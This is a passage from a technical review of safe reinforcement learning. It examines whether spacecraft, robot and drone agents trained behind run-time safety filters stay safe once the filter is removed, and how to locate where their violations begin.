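On the pendulum, SAC agents trained with corrected actions had a return of 985 and full-length episodes both with and without the filter. This isn't strong evidence that corrected actions suit off-policy learners, because the finished agents triggered only about 3 interventions in 1,000 episodes, which left the filter little to correct. The comparison also isn't entirely fair to PPO, because the settings list a discount factor of 0 for PPO on the pendulum and 0.99 for SAC. With a discount factor of 0, PPO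 optimizes only the immediate reward, so its objective doesn't account for an episode ending later.

In docking, corrected actions didn't help SAC either. Its violation counts without the filter were about the same as those of agents trained with the ordinary reward, and far higher than those of unfiltered agents with a violation penalty.

The reason may be that SAC still searches for the action with the highest estimated value, including actions that the filter never let it try. Gadipudi and colleagues avoided this by using implicit Q-learning, an off-policy method that estimates values only for actions in its data and then trains the policy to copy the best executed actions. Because a filter also keeps near-collision states out of the data, they also trained the policy to imitate the filter in artificial near-collision states. The resulting policies, which sensed only their local surroundings,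 had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without the filter. The two changes were tested together, so this result doesn't show how much implicit Q-learning contributed. SAC is also off-policy, so being off-policy can't explain the difference between the two methods.

### Differences between runs

Hamilton and colleagues say that whether an agent becomes dependent is partly due to chance and varies with the random seed. They cite the larger standard deviations in the rows where they found dependence. For success rates, however, the standard deviation depends only on the average. An episode either succeeds or fails, so an average of 0.34 always comes with a standard deviation of 0.47, the figure they report. Ten agents that each dock 30% of the time would have the same standard deviation as three agents that always dock and seven that never do.

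The seeds probably mattered, but the printed tables don't show how much individual agents differed. That information would help an engineer who will deploy only one agent, because an average success rate of 0.34 could mean that every agent is unreliable, or that a few are excellent and a simple test would find them.

The appendix happens to show how much the ten-agent averages vary. Each of the four filters has its own group of agents trained without any filter, so all four groups in a task should have learned equally well. On two-dimensional docking, their average success rates with the filter off ranged from 0.20 to 0.47 with the plain reward and from 0.68 to 0.93 with the violation penalty. Two averages can therefore differ by about 0.25 even when the training method is the same.

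Some of the differences the study reports are no larger than that. Agents trained behind the implicit simplex filter had a filter-off success rate of 0.34 without the intervention penalty and 0.46 with it, a gap that could easily be chance. The success rate of 0.93 for unfiltered agents with a violation penalty was the best of four similar groups, whose average was 0.76. Modest differences in success are therefore weak evidence that one filter is better than another.

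The violation counts are much more stable. The four unfiltered groups averaged between 126 and 144 violations with the plain reward and between 1.0 and 1.2 with the violation penalty. The difference between the two rewards is far too large for the choice of random seeds to explain.

### Follow-up work up to 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the full study. Hamilton includes it as a chapter in his doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (August 2022), and concludes that the reward function is the best place to teach safety. He says agents trained with safe exploration were less consistent at learning policies that didn't need the filter as a backup.

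The dissertation's questions for later work include whether penalties should grow with the seriousness of a violation, and whether soft rules, such as speed limits, need different treatment from hard ones, such as avoiding crashes. The answers could matter a great deal for dependence on run time assurance, because the docking agents mostly broke a soft rule and could often still complete the task.

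Scaled penalties have since become common. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* describes the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions as a usual choice. This penalty would have been large for an agent that proposed several times the thrust limit and small for one that slightly exceeded it. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking tasks, both agents would have received a penalty of 0.001.

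The same research group studied filtered training again in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, 2024). They trained PPO agents to fly around another spacecraft and inspect it while a barrier filter enforced nine safety rules, including limits on speed, temperature and battery charge. They used ten seeds and 5 million training steps per agent, stored the agent's proposed action, and did not penalize the agent when the filter intervened. Agents that trained with the filter broke a rule on about 0.2% of steps, compared with 4.7% for unfiltered agents.

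Dunlap and colleagues tested each policy only in the set-up it trained in, so we don't know what their filtered agents would do without the filter. Worryingly, the filtered agents needed about 46% more fuel than the unfiltered ones and three times the torque to inspect the same amount. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to the extra control needed to avoid unsafe states, but agents that constantly worked against the filter would also waste fuel.

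The unfiltered inspection agents broke the rules far less often than the unfiltered docking agents. Most of their violations were of the speed limit, and their reward had no speed-limit term. It did penalize fuel use, which the docking reward did not. The tasks differ in other ways, including a looser speed limit for inspection, but the comparison fits the idea that the task reward largely determines how an unfiltered agent behaves.

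These inspection agents chose an action every 10 seconds, while the filter could adjust the controls every second. Without the filter, nothing would correct the spacecraft's course between decisions, so even an agent that had learned to propose only safe actions might break a rule.

The group's other papers treat the filter as permanent or study different questions. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) holds that neural network controllers must run under a filter in the real world. *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices On Training Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the 880-agent study but examines what information an agent should receive.

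A similar experiment in *Learning When to Act* (May 2026) also leaves the question open. An agent chooses both a control action and how long to wait before the next one, on a pendulum, a cart with a pole, and a quadrotor. Removing the run time assurance reduced the time between actions by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, and the cart and quadrotor strayed much further from their targets. But the experiment switched off the filter's corrections and the intervention penalty together, so it can't show which of them had been helping.

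## Experiments with barrier and predictive filters on robot tasks

In the docking study, agents behind a filter received a far smaller penalty than agents without one, so it was hard to separate the effects of the filter and the penalty. Two robot studies come closer to separating them. In *CBF-RL*, from October 2025, a team at Caltech trained the same simulated robot with a barrier filter, with a safety reward, with both and with neither. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, from October 2024, researchers at the University of Toronto varied the intervention penalty a thousandfold on a simulated drone.

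### A simulated robot among obstacles

The CBF-RL robot is a disc that moves around a walled square, and its action is its velocity. Each episode has a new, safe starting position, a new goal and new obstacles. The barrier function h is the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle or wall, and the filter lets h shrink at a rate of at most αh.

If the nearest obstacle is half a metre to the east, α is 1, and the robot proposes to move east at 2 metres a second and north at 1, the filter cuts the eastward speed to 0.5 and leaves the northward speed unchanged. This takes one line of arithmetic because the filter uses only the nearest obstacle. Handling several obstacles at once would normally require an optimisation solver at every step, which is too slow for the 4,096 simulations the team ran in parallel. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware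 Computation* (2025) gives a faster calculation that makes CBF-RL training practical with several constraints.

The task reward depends mostly on progress. The robot earns 20 for a step at full speed towards the goal and 1 for reaching it. It loses 1 for hitting something and 10 for running out of time.

The safety reward is negative or zero and depends on the proposed velocity. One part is proportional to how far the proposal exceeds the approach limit. The other grows with the distance between the proposed and filtered velocities and levels off at a maximum. Both have a weight of 100, so a proposal 0.1 over the limit is penalized by about 14 per step, far more than the collision penalty.

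Unlike a squared penalty, the proportional part stays noticeable near the limit. An excess of 0.01 still adds a penalty of about 1 per step, which gives the robot a clear incentive to correct even small overshoots.

The team trained four policies with PPO and ran them in 1,000 random test environments. At test time, each policy used its average action instead of sampling one, so random choices can't explain its failures. The table shows how often each policy reached the goal.

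| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety reward | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Both ("dual") | 99.0% | 92.7% |

### What the filter contributed

The filter-only policy's success rate fell by 60 percentage points when the team removed its filter. But the policy trained with neither the filter nor the safety reward also failed in almost half of the environments, so only the 13-point gap between these two policies can be an effect of training behind the filter. The random choice of test environments would typically produce a gap of about 2 points, which is too small to explain the 13-point gap. However, the table gives only one success rate per method and does not show the spread across training seeds.

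This pattern resembles the docking results, where most of the loss also came from a reward that didn't discourage the unsafe behaviour. In CBF-RL, though, the policy trained behind the filter did clearly worse without it than a policy trained the ordinary way. We would expect this if the filter made unsafe and safe proposals equally valuable, because the ordinary agent learned from its crashes.

Most of the policy's ability to run without a filter came from the safety reward. With no filter, the dual policy reached the goal in 927 environments and the reward-only policy in 919, a difference well within chance. One plotted example shows only the dual policy reaching the goal, but the reward-only policy was about as reliable over the whole test.

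The filter helped most clearly during training, when both policies that trained behind it converged faster and avoided violations. These benefits matter a great deal to an engineer who trains on a real machine, but much less to one who trains in simulation and cares only about the finished policy.

The filter may also have helped when the team repeated the experiment with random noise in the robot's movement, scaled to 20% of its top speed. Without a filter, the dual policy's success rate fell by 1 point to 91.7%, while the reward-only policy's fell by 4.3 points to 87.6%. The 4-point gap between them is about three times what chance in the test environments would typically produce, but different training seeds could plausibly produce a gap that large. With the filter on, the dual policy still reached the goal 99.0% of the time.

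The Caltech team concludes that CBF-RL allows safe deployment without a run-time filter. The dual policy did well compared with the filter-only policy, but it failed in 73 of 1,000 environments without the filter and in 10 with it, so removing the filter made failure about seven times as likely. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure would do.

The results would be easier to interpret if the team had also run two other policies behind a filter. The first is the policy trained with neither component. If it had also succeeded about 99% of the time with a filter, then filtered training would have added little to the final performance of a robot that keeps its filter. The second is the reward-only policy. Because its safety reward already uses the filter's corrections, it may not need the filter at run time any more than the dual policy does.

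### A humanoid without a run-time filter

The team also trained a dual policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid and moved it from simulation to the real robot without further training. They ran the physical tests without a safety filter. The team argues that noisy estimates of the robot's position make such filters hard to use on real hardware.

In the first task, the robot had to avoid obstacles even when its operator's velocity command would have sent it into one. It located them with a camera, treated them as cylinders, and changed its speed to avoid them.

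The second task was climbing stairs, where the danger is that a toe hits the front of the next step. During training, the barrier function measured the horizontal distance between the moving foot and that step. The real robot could not see the stairs and had to infer their height and depth from sensors in its own body. It climbed wooden stairs with 14-centimetre steps and two outdoor concrete staircases.

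The most informative comparison used steps 30 centimetres high. A robot running the dual policy climbed up and down them, while one running a policy trained without the CBF-RL changes caught its feet and stumbled. The comparison left out the filter-only and reward-only policies, so it can't show which component made the difference. The stair reward also included changes separate from the barrier function, such as a new target for how high to lift the foot and a penalty on foot force. If the ordinary policy was trained without those changes too, they may explain some of the improvement.

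These tests show that a policy trained behind a filter can perform a hard physical task without one. The team reports individual runs rather than success counts, so the tests don't give a failure rate. A robot that fails in 7% of attempts, like the dual policy in the navigation test, could easily complete a handful of demonstrations without failing.

### A drone and eight penalties

The Toronto researchers used a predictive filter and studied three changes to ordinary training:

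- filtering the agent's actions
- penalising corrections in proportion to their squared size
- starting episodes only from states that the filter can certify as safe

The simulated drone had to fly a figure eight in 5 seconds, with limits on its position, speed, tilt and rotation. It controlled the thrust of its four rotors 50 times a second and earned a reward of up to 1 per step for staying close to the reference path, so the highest possible return was 250. The researchers trained PPO agents with every combination of the three changes, using five random seeds each, and tested them from 100 starting points.

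All three changes helped when the filter stayed on. Safe starting states improved learning speed and the final return, filtering the actions nearly eliminated violations during training, and the correction penalty made the controls smoother. Combining them gave the best return, about 7% higher than ordinary training. The filter's calculations made each training step take five times as long, but agents trained with filtered actions and safe starts reached 80% of their final return in a tenth of the time ordinary agents needed.

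The researchers designed the method for drones that keep their filters, and most of their results are for that case, but they removed the filter in one test. The next table shows the average returns, with the agents trained behind the filter in the lower half. Those agents had all three changes and differed only in the weight of the correction penalty. The others trained without a filter and received a fixed penalty for each violation.

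| Training | Penalty | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter | 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 |
| No filter | 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| No filter | 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 |
| Filter | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a penalty weight of 0.1 or 1, the drones performed very poorly without the filter. Their return of 11 is what a perfect drone would earn in about a fifth of a second, so most of them probably lost the path almost immediately. With a weight of 10 or 100, the average return was the same with and without the filter.

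A weight of 1 gave the highest return with the filter on, so an engineer choosing a training method from those results would pick it, but it was close to the worst choice once the filter was removed. A weight of 10 lowered the return by less than 2% with the filter on and preserved almost all of it with the filter off. This is better evidence about the size of the penalty than the docking study provides, because everything else about the agents' training stayed the same.

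The smaller penalties may have been weak because of the units. A Crazyflie, the small drone in this study, weighs about 30 grams and hovers on less than 0.1 newtons of thrust per rotor. If the penalty uses corrections in newtons, a correction as large as the drone's whole hovering thrust would reduce the reward by only about 0.02 at a weight of 1, or 2% of the reward for a step of good flying. At a weight of 10, the reduction would be about 0.2, which would influence the agent's learning more.

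Even at a weight of 10, removing the filter made the drones less reliable. The average return stayed at 211, but the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50. Since the maximum return is 250, a spread that large must come mostly from a few very bad flights. For example, the numbers would fit if about 95% of flights earned around 222 and the rest earned almost nothing. At a weight of 100, the standard deviation rose only from 13 to 19, which suggests far fewer total failures.

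### Why a good return doesn't mean a safe flight

The return measures only how closely the drone follows its path. When the researchers removed the filter, every group of agents broke the limits, including those with the largest penalties. Larger penalties led to fewer violations, but the researchers report these counts only in plots.

The researchers set the position limits 5% smaller than the figure eight, so a drone that tracks the path perfectly has to violate them. This helps explain why agents trained without a filter earned more when they flew without one, since the filter kept them from following the path at its edges. The agent with the highest return in the table, 229.0, is therefore not an example of safe behaviour.

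However, the drone gains little reward by crossing the limit. Staying 10 centimetres short of the reference loses it only about 2% of that step's reward, so even a moderate penalty should keep it inside. The penalised agents still broke the limits, which suggests that they had trouble controlling the drone precisely near the boundary or had learned too little about what to do after crossing it.

The filter-off test covers only agents with all three training changes, so it can't show whether safe starting states made them more dependent on the filter by keeping difficult positions out of their training. It also has no filtered agent with a penalty of zero, which would be the closest match to CBF-RL's filter-only policy, though the agent with a penalty weight of 0.1 probably comes near it.

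The researchers also flew five controllers on a real Crazyflie, five times each, but always with the filter on, so these flights didn't test the controllers without it. The filter-trained controller with a weight of 1 earned 316 out of a possible 375, compared with 264 for an agent trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. This shows that the training changes can help a real drone that keeps its filter. In simulation, a policy trained with the same weight failed when the filter was removed.

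### Earlier warnings about dependence

The Toronto researchers cite Li, Kalabić and Chu (2018), Wang (2022), and Dunlap, Mote and colleagues (2023) when they warn that an agent may become dependent on its filter, but they give no figures with these citations for agents running without one. The three works differ in the information about danger that the learner received, which matters more here than their shared warning.

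Li and colleagues kept their learner inside a precomputed set of safe states and replaced the whole reward with a fixed negative number whenever the learner broke a constraint. Wang used a barrier filter for motion planning and penalised the agent in proportion to the size of each correction. Dunlap and colleagues trained agents to dock satellites, used a constant penalty, and aimed to phase the filter out during training.

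The Toronto researchers also cite Wang for the remedy of penalising corrections. Their own table supports the warning, but the remedy only partly worked. A proportional penalty prevented the collapse in return only when it was large enough, and it never eliminated violations. They conclude that engineers shouldn't remove the filter even after training with a penalty.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives similar but more general advice. It warns that a policy trained behind a barrier filter on executed actions may rely on the filter, and that a policy trained without one may never learn to act safely. Its third option is to include the size of the corrections, the distance from the barrier or an explicit safety term in training. The dual policy in CBF-RL is an example.

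### Adding a filter after training

Adding a filter after training, like removing one, changes the conditions a policy trained under. The return of the drones trained without a filter or penalty fell about 10%, from 222 to 200, when the researchers switched the filter on. *FAITH*, from October 2026, also reports a lower return when PPO trained without the filter and was tested with it, because the agent hadn't adapted to the filter's corrections.

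The effect can be larger for robots that learn by imitation. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) added safety filters to robot arms trained on recorded demonstrations. When a person was nearby, the arm succeeded in 43% of attempts with a barrier filter and 80% with a filter that slowed the arm along its intended path. The barrier filter pushed the arm away from the person and into positions that the demonstrations didn't cover, and the policy often couldn't recover.

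These experiments show that a policy can fail when adding a filter changes which states it visits, even though it works properly in familiar conditions. A policy trained behind a filter faces the same problem when the filter is removed. The experiments don't measure this filter dependence, because their policies had never trained behind a filter.

Some recent work avoids the problem by using the same filter in training and deployment. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, robots learn to play a competitive game in which each tries to reach a target area. The filter's interventions are part of the game, and the robots learn tactics that avoid triggering it unnecessarily. An agent that learns to do this might do better without its filter than one that triggers it constantly, but the method depends on keeping the filter.

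*Learning When to Act* also keeps its filter at deployment, and compares against a policy trained without one. On a three-dimensional quadrotor, the policy trained without the filter tilted the aircraft roughly twice as far, while the time between control decisions barely changed. This comparison does not test an agent that trains with a filter and then runs without it.

### Different measures and imperfect filters

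The two main studies measure different things, so their numbers need care when we put them side by side.

| Experiment | Success | Violation | Where the filter is approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF-RL, simulated navigation | Reaching the goal | Hitting an obstacle or wall | Considers only the nearest obstacle; ignores motion noise |
| CBF-RL, humanoid | Completing the course, without a success count | Getting too close to an obstacle; toe hitting a stair | Simplifies the robot to a moving point or a single foot |
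| Drone, simulated | Return for following the path | A step outside any limit | Allows small violations at a cost |
| Drone, real flights | Return for following the path | A step outside any limit | Uses a simple linear model; doesn't cover the largest model errors |

In CBF-RL, an episode with a collision counts as a failure, so a success rate of 92.7% means that at most 7.3% of episodes had a collision. Some of the failures may have been timeouts. Drone violations are more like the spacecraft's speeding, in that a policy can break a limit hundreds of times and still have an excellent return. The heavily penalised drones kept their full return, but this doesn't show that they were safer than the dual policy.

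The CBF-RL filter is closest to exact in the noise-free navigation task. The CBF-RL paper proves that a barrier filter designed for continuous time keeps a discrete simulation safe up to an error that shrinks with the time step. For a single round obstacle, the filter errs on the safe side, because a robot moving sideways past the obstacle ends up slightly further away than the formula assumes.

The proof doesn't quite cover the navigation task because it assumes a smooth barrier function, and the distance to the nearest obstacle has a kink wherever the nearest obstacle changes. In a narrow gap, the filter limits the robot's speed towards the closer obstacle but not towards the other one until the robot has moved. With short time steps this should rarely matter. The filter's imperfections could account for part of the 1% failure rate with the filter on, although some of those failures could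 equally be timeouts.

In simulation, the drone's filter allowed a few violations during training because the researchers had softened the limits so that a solution always existed. The model was less accurate on the real drone. The researchers set the error allowance there at 0.0515, the average error plus three standard deviations, rather than at the largest observed error of 0.1267, which outliers had pushed up. The filter therefore can't guarantee safety when the error exceeds 0.0515.

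A learned filter, like the policy trained behind it, can also have too little dangerous experience to learn from. FAITH normally trains its filter partly on data from a backup policy. Replacing that data with runs of the filtered task policy made safety worse, possibly because the filter then had to judge actions unlike any in its data.

Training with an imperfect filter isn't necessarily worse preparation for running without one, since the docking agents seem to have benefited from the large penalties they received when their simplex filters let violations through. Neither CBF-RL nor the drone study varied how many violations its filter let through. A simple test on the drone would keep the correction penalty at 1, the weight at which the policy collapsed, add a penalty for actual violations, and loosen the filter in stages to see whether the return without the filter recovers.

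## The states in which violations occur

Most experiments that remove the shield report how often the policy breaks the safety rule, but not in which states, although this affects the choice of remedy. If violations occur in a few known states, an engineer can keep the shield active there. A policy that never learned to recover from mistakes needs practice beyond the safety boundary, and one that enters unfamiliar states needs more varied training.

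### Three places to look

The docking spacecraft's speed limit at 100 metres is about 0.41 metres a second. If it is flying at 0.40 there and the policy commands more speed, it can exceed the limit. The filter blocked that command in training, so the violation starts in a state where the filter used to intervene.

A spacecraft already flying at 0.6 is over the speed limit. If the filter never let it go that fast in training, the policy may not have learned to brake. The spacecraft could also be within the limit but on a course that never occurred in filtered training. The filter had no reason to act there, and the policy may speed because the situation is new to it.

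A map of violations alone can't separate these cases, because every violation is past the boundary by definition. Testers also need to know where each sequence of violations began. As in Wagener and colleagues' proof, a run without the filter matches one with it until the policy takes an action that the filter would have blocked. If the filter is reliable, no violation can occur before that action. Drift into unfamiliar states therefore starts after it, unless conditions have changed since training. The Snake agent may drift in this way after surviving a slightly risky exit.

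Testers could tell the cases apart by running the filter in the background, where it records the actions it would have blocked without changing them. If violations directly follow actions that the filter often blocked in training, the policy never learned to avoid those actions. If a policy that starts just past the boundary doesn't return, it lacks recovery skills. If the first violation comes many steps after the first action the filter would have blocked, and occurs in a state unlike the training data, that suggests drift.

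### How much of a docking flight breaks the rule

Hamilton and colleagues published average violation counts and episode lengths, but not the positions where violations occurred. For example, PPO agents trained behind the explicit barrier filter without a penalty averaged 127 violations in 137 steps when they ran two-dimensional docking without the filter.

The next table gives such averages as shares of steps for PPO agents in two dimensions and compares them with how often the filter intervened when it was on.

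| Filter and reward in training | Steps with an intervention, filter on | Steps with a violation, filter off | Estimated average speed above the limit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit barrier, ordinary | 88% | 92% | 0.4–0.5 |
| Implicit barrier, ordinary | 88% | 93% | 0.5–0.6 |
| Explicit simplex, ordinary | 69% | 67% | 0.3 |
| Implicit simplex, ordinary | 28% | 84% | 0.5–0.6 |
| Explicit barrier, penalty | 39% | 39% | 0.1 |
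| Implicit barrier, penalty | 41% | 43% | 0.1 |
| Implicit simplex, penalty | 18% | 36% | 0.2–0.3 |
| Explicit simplex, penalty | 0.2% | 0.2% | too few violations |

In six of the eight groups, the share of the flight spent in violation is within five percentage points of the share during which the filter used to intervene. We would expect this if violations occur where the filter used to act.

A filter doesn't necessarily intervene only where the agent would otherwise break the rule. Agents trained without a filter, but with a penalty for speeding, triggered the explicit barrier filter on 17% of steps but broke the speed limit on only 0.2% of steps when run without it. A barrier filter also slows a spacecraft that is approaching the limit but wouldn't have crossed it.

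The implicit simplex filter doesn't fit the pattern, probably because its corrections were much larger than those of the barrier filters. One correction may have slowed the spacecraft enough to keep it within the safety constraints for several steps.

The last column is calculated from the average returns. Each speeding step reduces the reward by 0.1, plus 0.1 for every metre a second above the limit, so subtracting the other rewards from the return gives the total speeding penalty, and from that the total excess speed. The ranges cover the different ways the failed flights could have ended. As a check, the estimate for the explicit barrier filter without a penalty implies a speed of about 0.8 metres a second, which is roughly what a spacecraft needs to cover 105 metres in 137 steps.

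When trained without a penalty, most of the dependent agents flew at roughly twice the speed limit for most of the journey. The penalised barrier-filter agents also broke the limit for about 40% of the flight, but only by about 0.1 metres a second.

These percentages are ratios of averages, and they don't show which steps were illegal. They are most informative when episodes have similar lengths, as in the flights that averaged 137 steps with a standard deviation of 32. Unfiltered agents with the plain reward in the same group averaged 288 steps with a standard deviation of 318, so their 44% share probably mixes short flights that sped nearly all the way with long ones that hardly sped.

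The 137-step flights contained about 10 steps each within the speed limit, which is the difference between the two averages. Many of those steps were probably at the beginning, because the spacecraft starts at rest and has to accelerate before it can exceed the limit. The agents seem to have broken the limit almost as soon as they could.

### Could the speeding spacecraft slow down?

Flights that ended in docking help show where violations occur, because a spacecraft can dock only below 0.2 metres a second, which is within the speed limit at any distance. The penalised agents trained with the explicit barrier filter docked in 80% of flights without it. The number of violations varied so little between flights, with a standard deviation of 48, that the successful flights must have averaged at least 128 violations each. In those flights, the agents exceeded the speed limit for at least two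 minutes on average, then slowed enough to dock.

So an inability to recover can't explain most of their violations. The tiny intervention penalty is a better explanation.

The agents trained behind the same filter without a penalty docked far less often once the filter was removed, and they may have had a real braking problem. The filter had done much of their braking, and at twice the speed they would also have had to start braking much earlier than in training.

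The few violations by agents that didn't become dependent on the filter follow a different pattern, clustering in some flights. Agents trained with the explicit simplex filter and a penalty averaged 1.2 violations per flight with a standard deviation of 2.3, but the standard deviation would be about 1.1 if violations were independent and equally likely in every flight. The violations cluster either because some starting positions are harder or because one violation leads to the next. Unfiltered agents with a speeding penalty had the same pattern, so the clustering isn't a sign of filtered training.

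### Agents that broke the rule at every step

Corrected-action training produced the most extreme result. In three-dimensional docking, PPO agents trained this way behind the explicit simplex filter averaged 14.753 steps and 14.753 violations per episode when run without the filter. For agents trained behind the implicit simplex filter, both averages were 15.259. Since an episode can't contain more violations than steps, these agents were in violation at every step of every episode.

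The average return implies speeds more than 10 metres a second above the limit, which should have been impossible under the dynamics that Hamilton and colleagues give. At the listed mass and thrust, the spacecraft gains at most about 0.14 metres a second per step. Starting at rest, it couldn't exceed a limit of 0.41 metres a second on its first two steps, and after 15 steps it would have moved less than 20 metres.

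The simulator almost certainly applied more thrust than the paper lists. On a real spacecraft with weaker thrusters, the same policy would start speeding later and take much longer to fail, so an operator might have time to step in.

The result is also specific to PPO. SAC agents trained on corrected actions broke the rule on 45% to 65% of their steps, depending on the filter and the number of dimensions.

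### Where collisions begin

A collision ends the run, so evidence about collisions must come from earlier steps. In *CBF-RL*'s navigation task, removing the filter lowered the success rate of the policy trained with only the filter by 60 percentage points. Without added noise, the simulation has no randomness after the start and the policy always uses its average action, so runs with and without the filter can end differently only in environments where the filter intervenes. The filter must therefore have intervened in roughly 60% of environments or more, which means the failures aren't limited to a handful of unusual layouts.

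*CBF-RL* plots the robot's paths for one example environment. Such a plot shows where a robot hit an obstacle or a wall, but not where the filter would first have slowed it down. The barrier function could be used to find that point, because the filter would intervene when the function's value falls too fast, usually before the crash.

The Caltech team plots this function for a humanoid that walked the obstacle course without a filter. In photographs of the 30-centimetre stairs, the team also marks where the ordinary policy, which had never trained behind a filter, broke the barrier condition and where its foot hit a step. The same plots for the filter-only policy would show where it begins to depend on the filter.

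In Snake, the decision that leads to a crash always happens at a crossing. Könighofer and colleagues expected the danger to be greatest near the opponent, where the risk-seeking agent tries to cut the opponent off. The danger at a crossing also depends on the opponent's next move. In one of their examples, both exits are risky until the opponent chooses a corridor, and the risks then change before the agent reaches the crossing.

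The safety rule forbids three kinds of crash: head to head, into the other snake's body, and into the agent's own body. The plotted counts combine all three. Counting them separately would be an easy first test, because an agent can crash into its own body far from the opponent. If the shield-trained agents often crashed into their own bodies, closeness to the opponent couldn't fully explain the violations.

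In an Evade example from Carr and colleagues, the shield blocks a move south at step 9, and the agent goes east instead. At step 25, the shield blocks both south and east, and the agent scans the grid to locate the other robot. The agent loses little in either case. The blocked moves rarely lead to a crash, so a map of interventions would include many places where removing the shield does almost no harm.

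A crash can also happen later than the mistake that led to it. In Obstacle, a map of crashes would mark the trap that the unshielded agent hit at step 4, but the mistake began at step 2, when the agent was unsure which column it was in.

### Measuring it directly

None of these examples maps the states where a filter-trained policy fails. Such a map would be easy to draw for docking because the main safety rule depends only on distance and speed. Testers could plot every step of the filter-off flights by distance and speed, draw the speed limit as a line, and mark the actions that a filter running in the background would have blocked. A second plot of the training data would show which regions the agent had practised in.

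The *CBF-RL* navigation task would be another good place to start. It has published sample code, and its filter-only policy fails often enough to give testers plenty to classify.

Testers also need a record of where the filter acted in training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) plots part of such a record for a drifting car, comparing the path curvature the agent proposed with the curvature after filtering. In an early episode, the filter made heavy corrections, but the car still strayed so far from its path that the episode ended. Corrections were rarer in a later episode and rarer still in the last. This shows that the places where a filter acts can change during training, though all three episodes ran with the filter on and so can't show what happens without it. The record should therefore separate early interventions from those that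 continued to the end of training.

To test recovery, experimenters have to choose the starting states themselves. *Safety Filtering While Training*, a drone study, drew random starting states and rejected those from which its filter could not find a safe plan. A recovery test could start from the rejected states. No controller could recover from some of them, so testers would have to compare the policy with an unfiltered agent or a strong conventional controller from the same states.

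*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar idea to train the filter itself. After each evaluation, it shifts the starting states towards regions where the filter failed but could still have kept the system safe. These regions are also the most informative places to test a policy without its filter, because staying safe there is still possible but requires the right actions.

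Formal verification can check a property for a whole region of states, not only for the states chosen for testing. For example, it can check that the policy never commands a speed above the limit anywhere within 100 metres. Carr and colleagues suggest that this may be easier once the shield is removed, because the analysis no longer has to include it. For their own agents, however, the analysis would still have to include the program that tracks the possible states.
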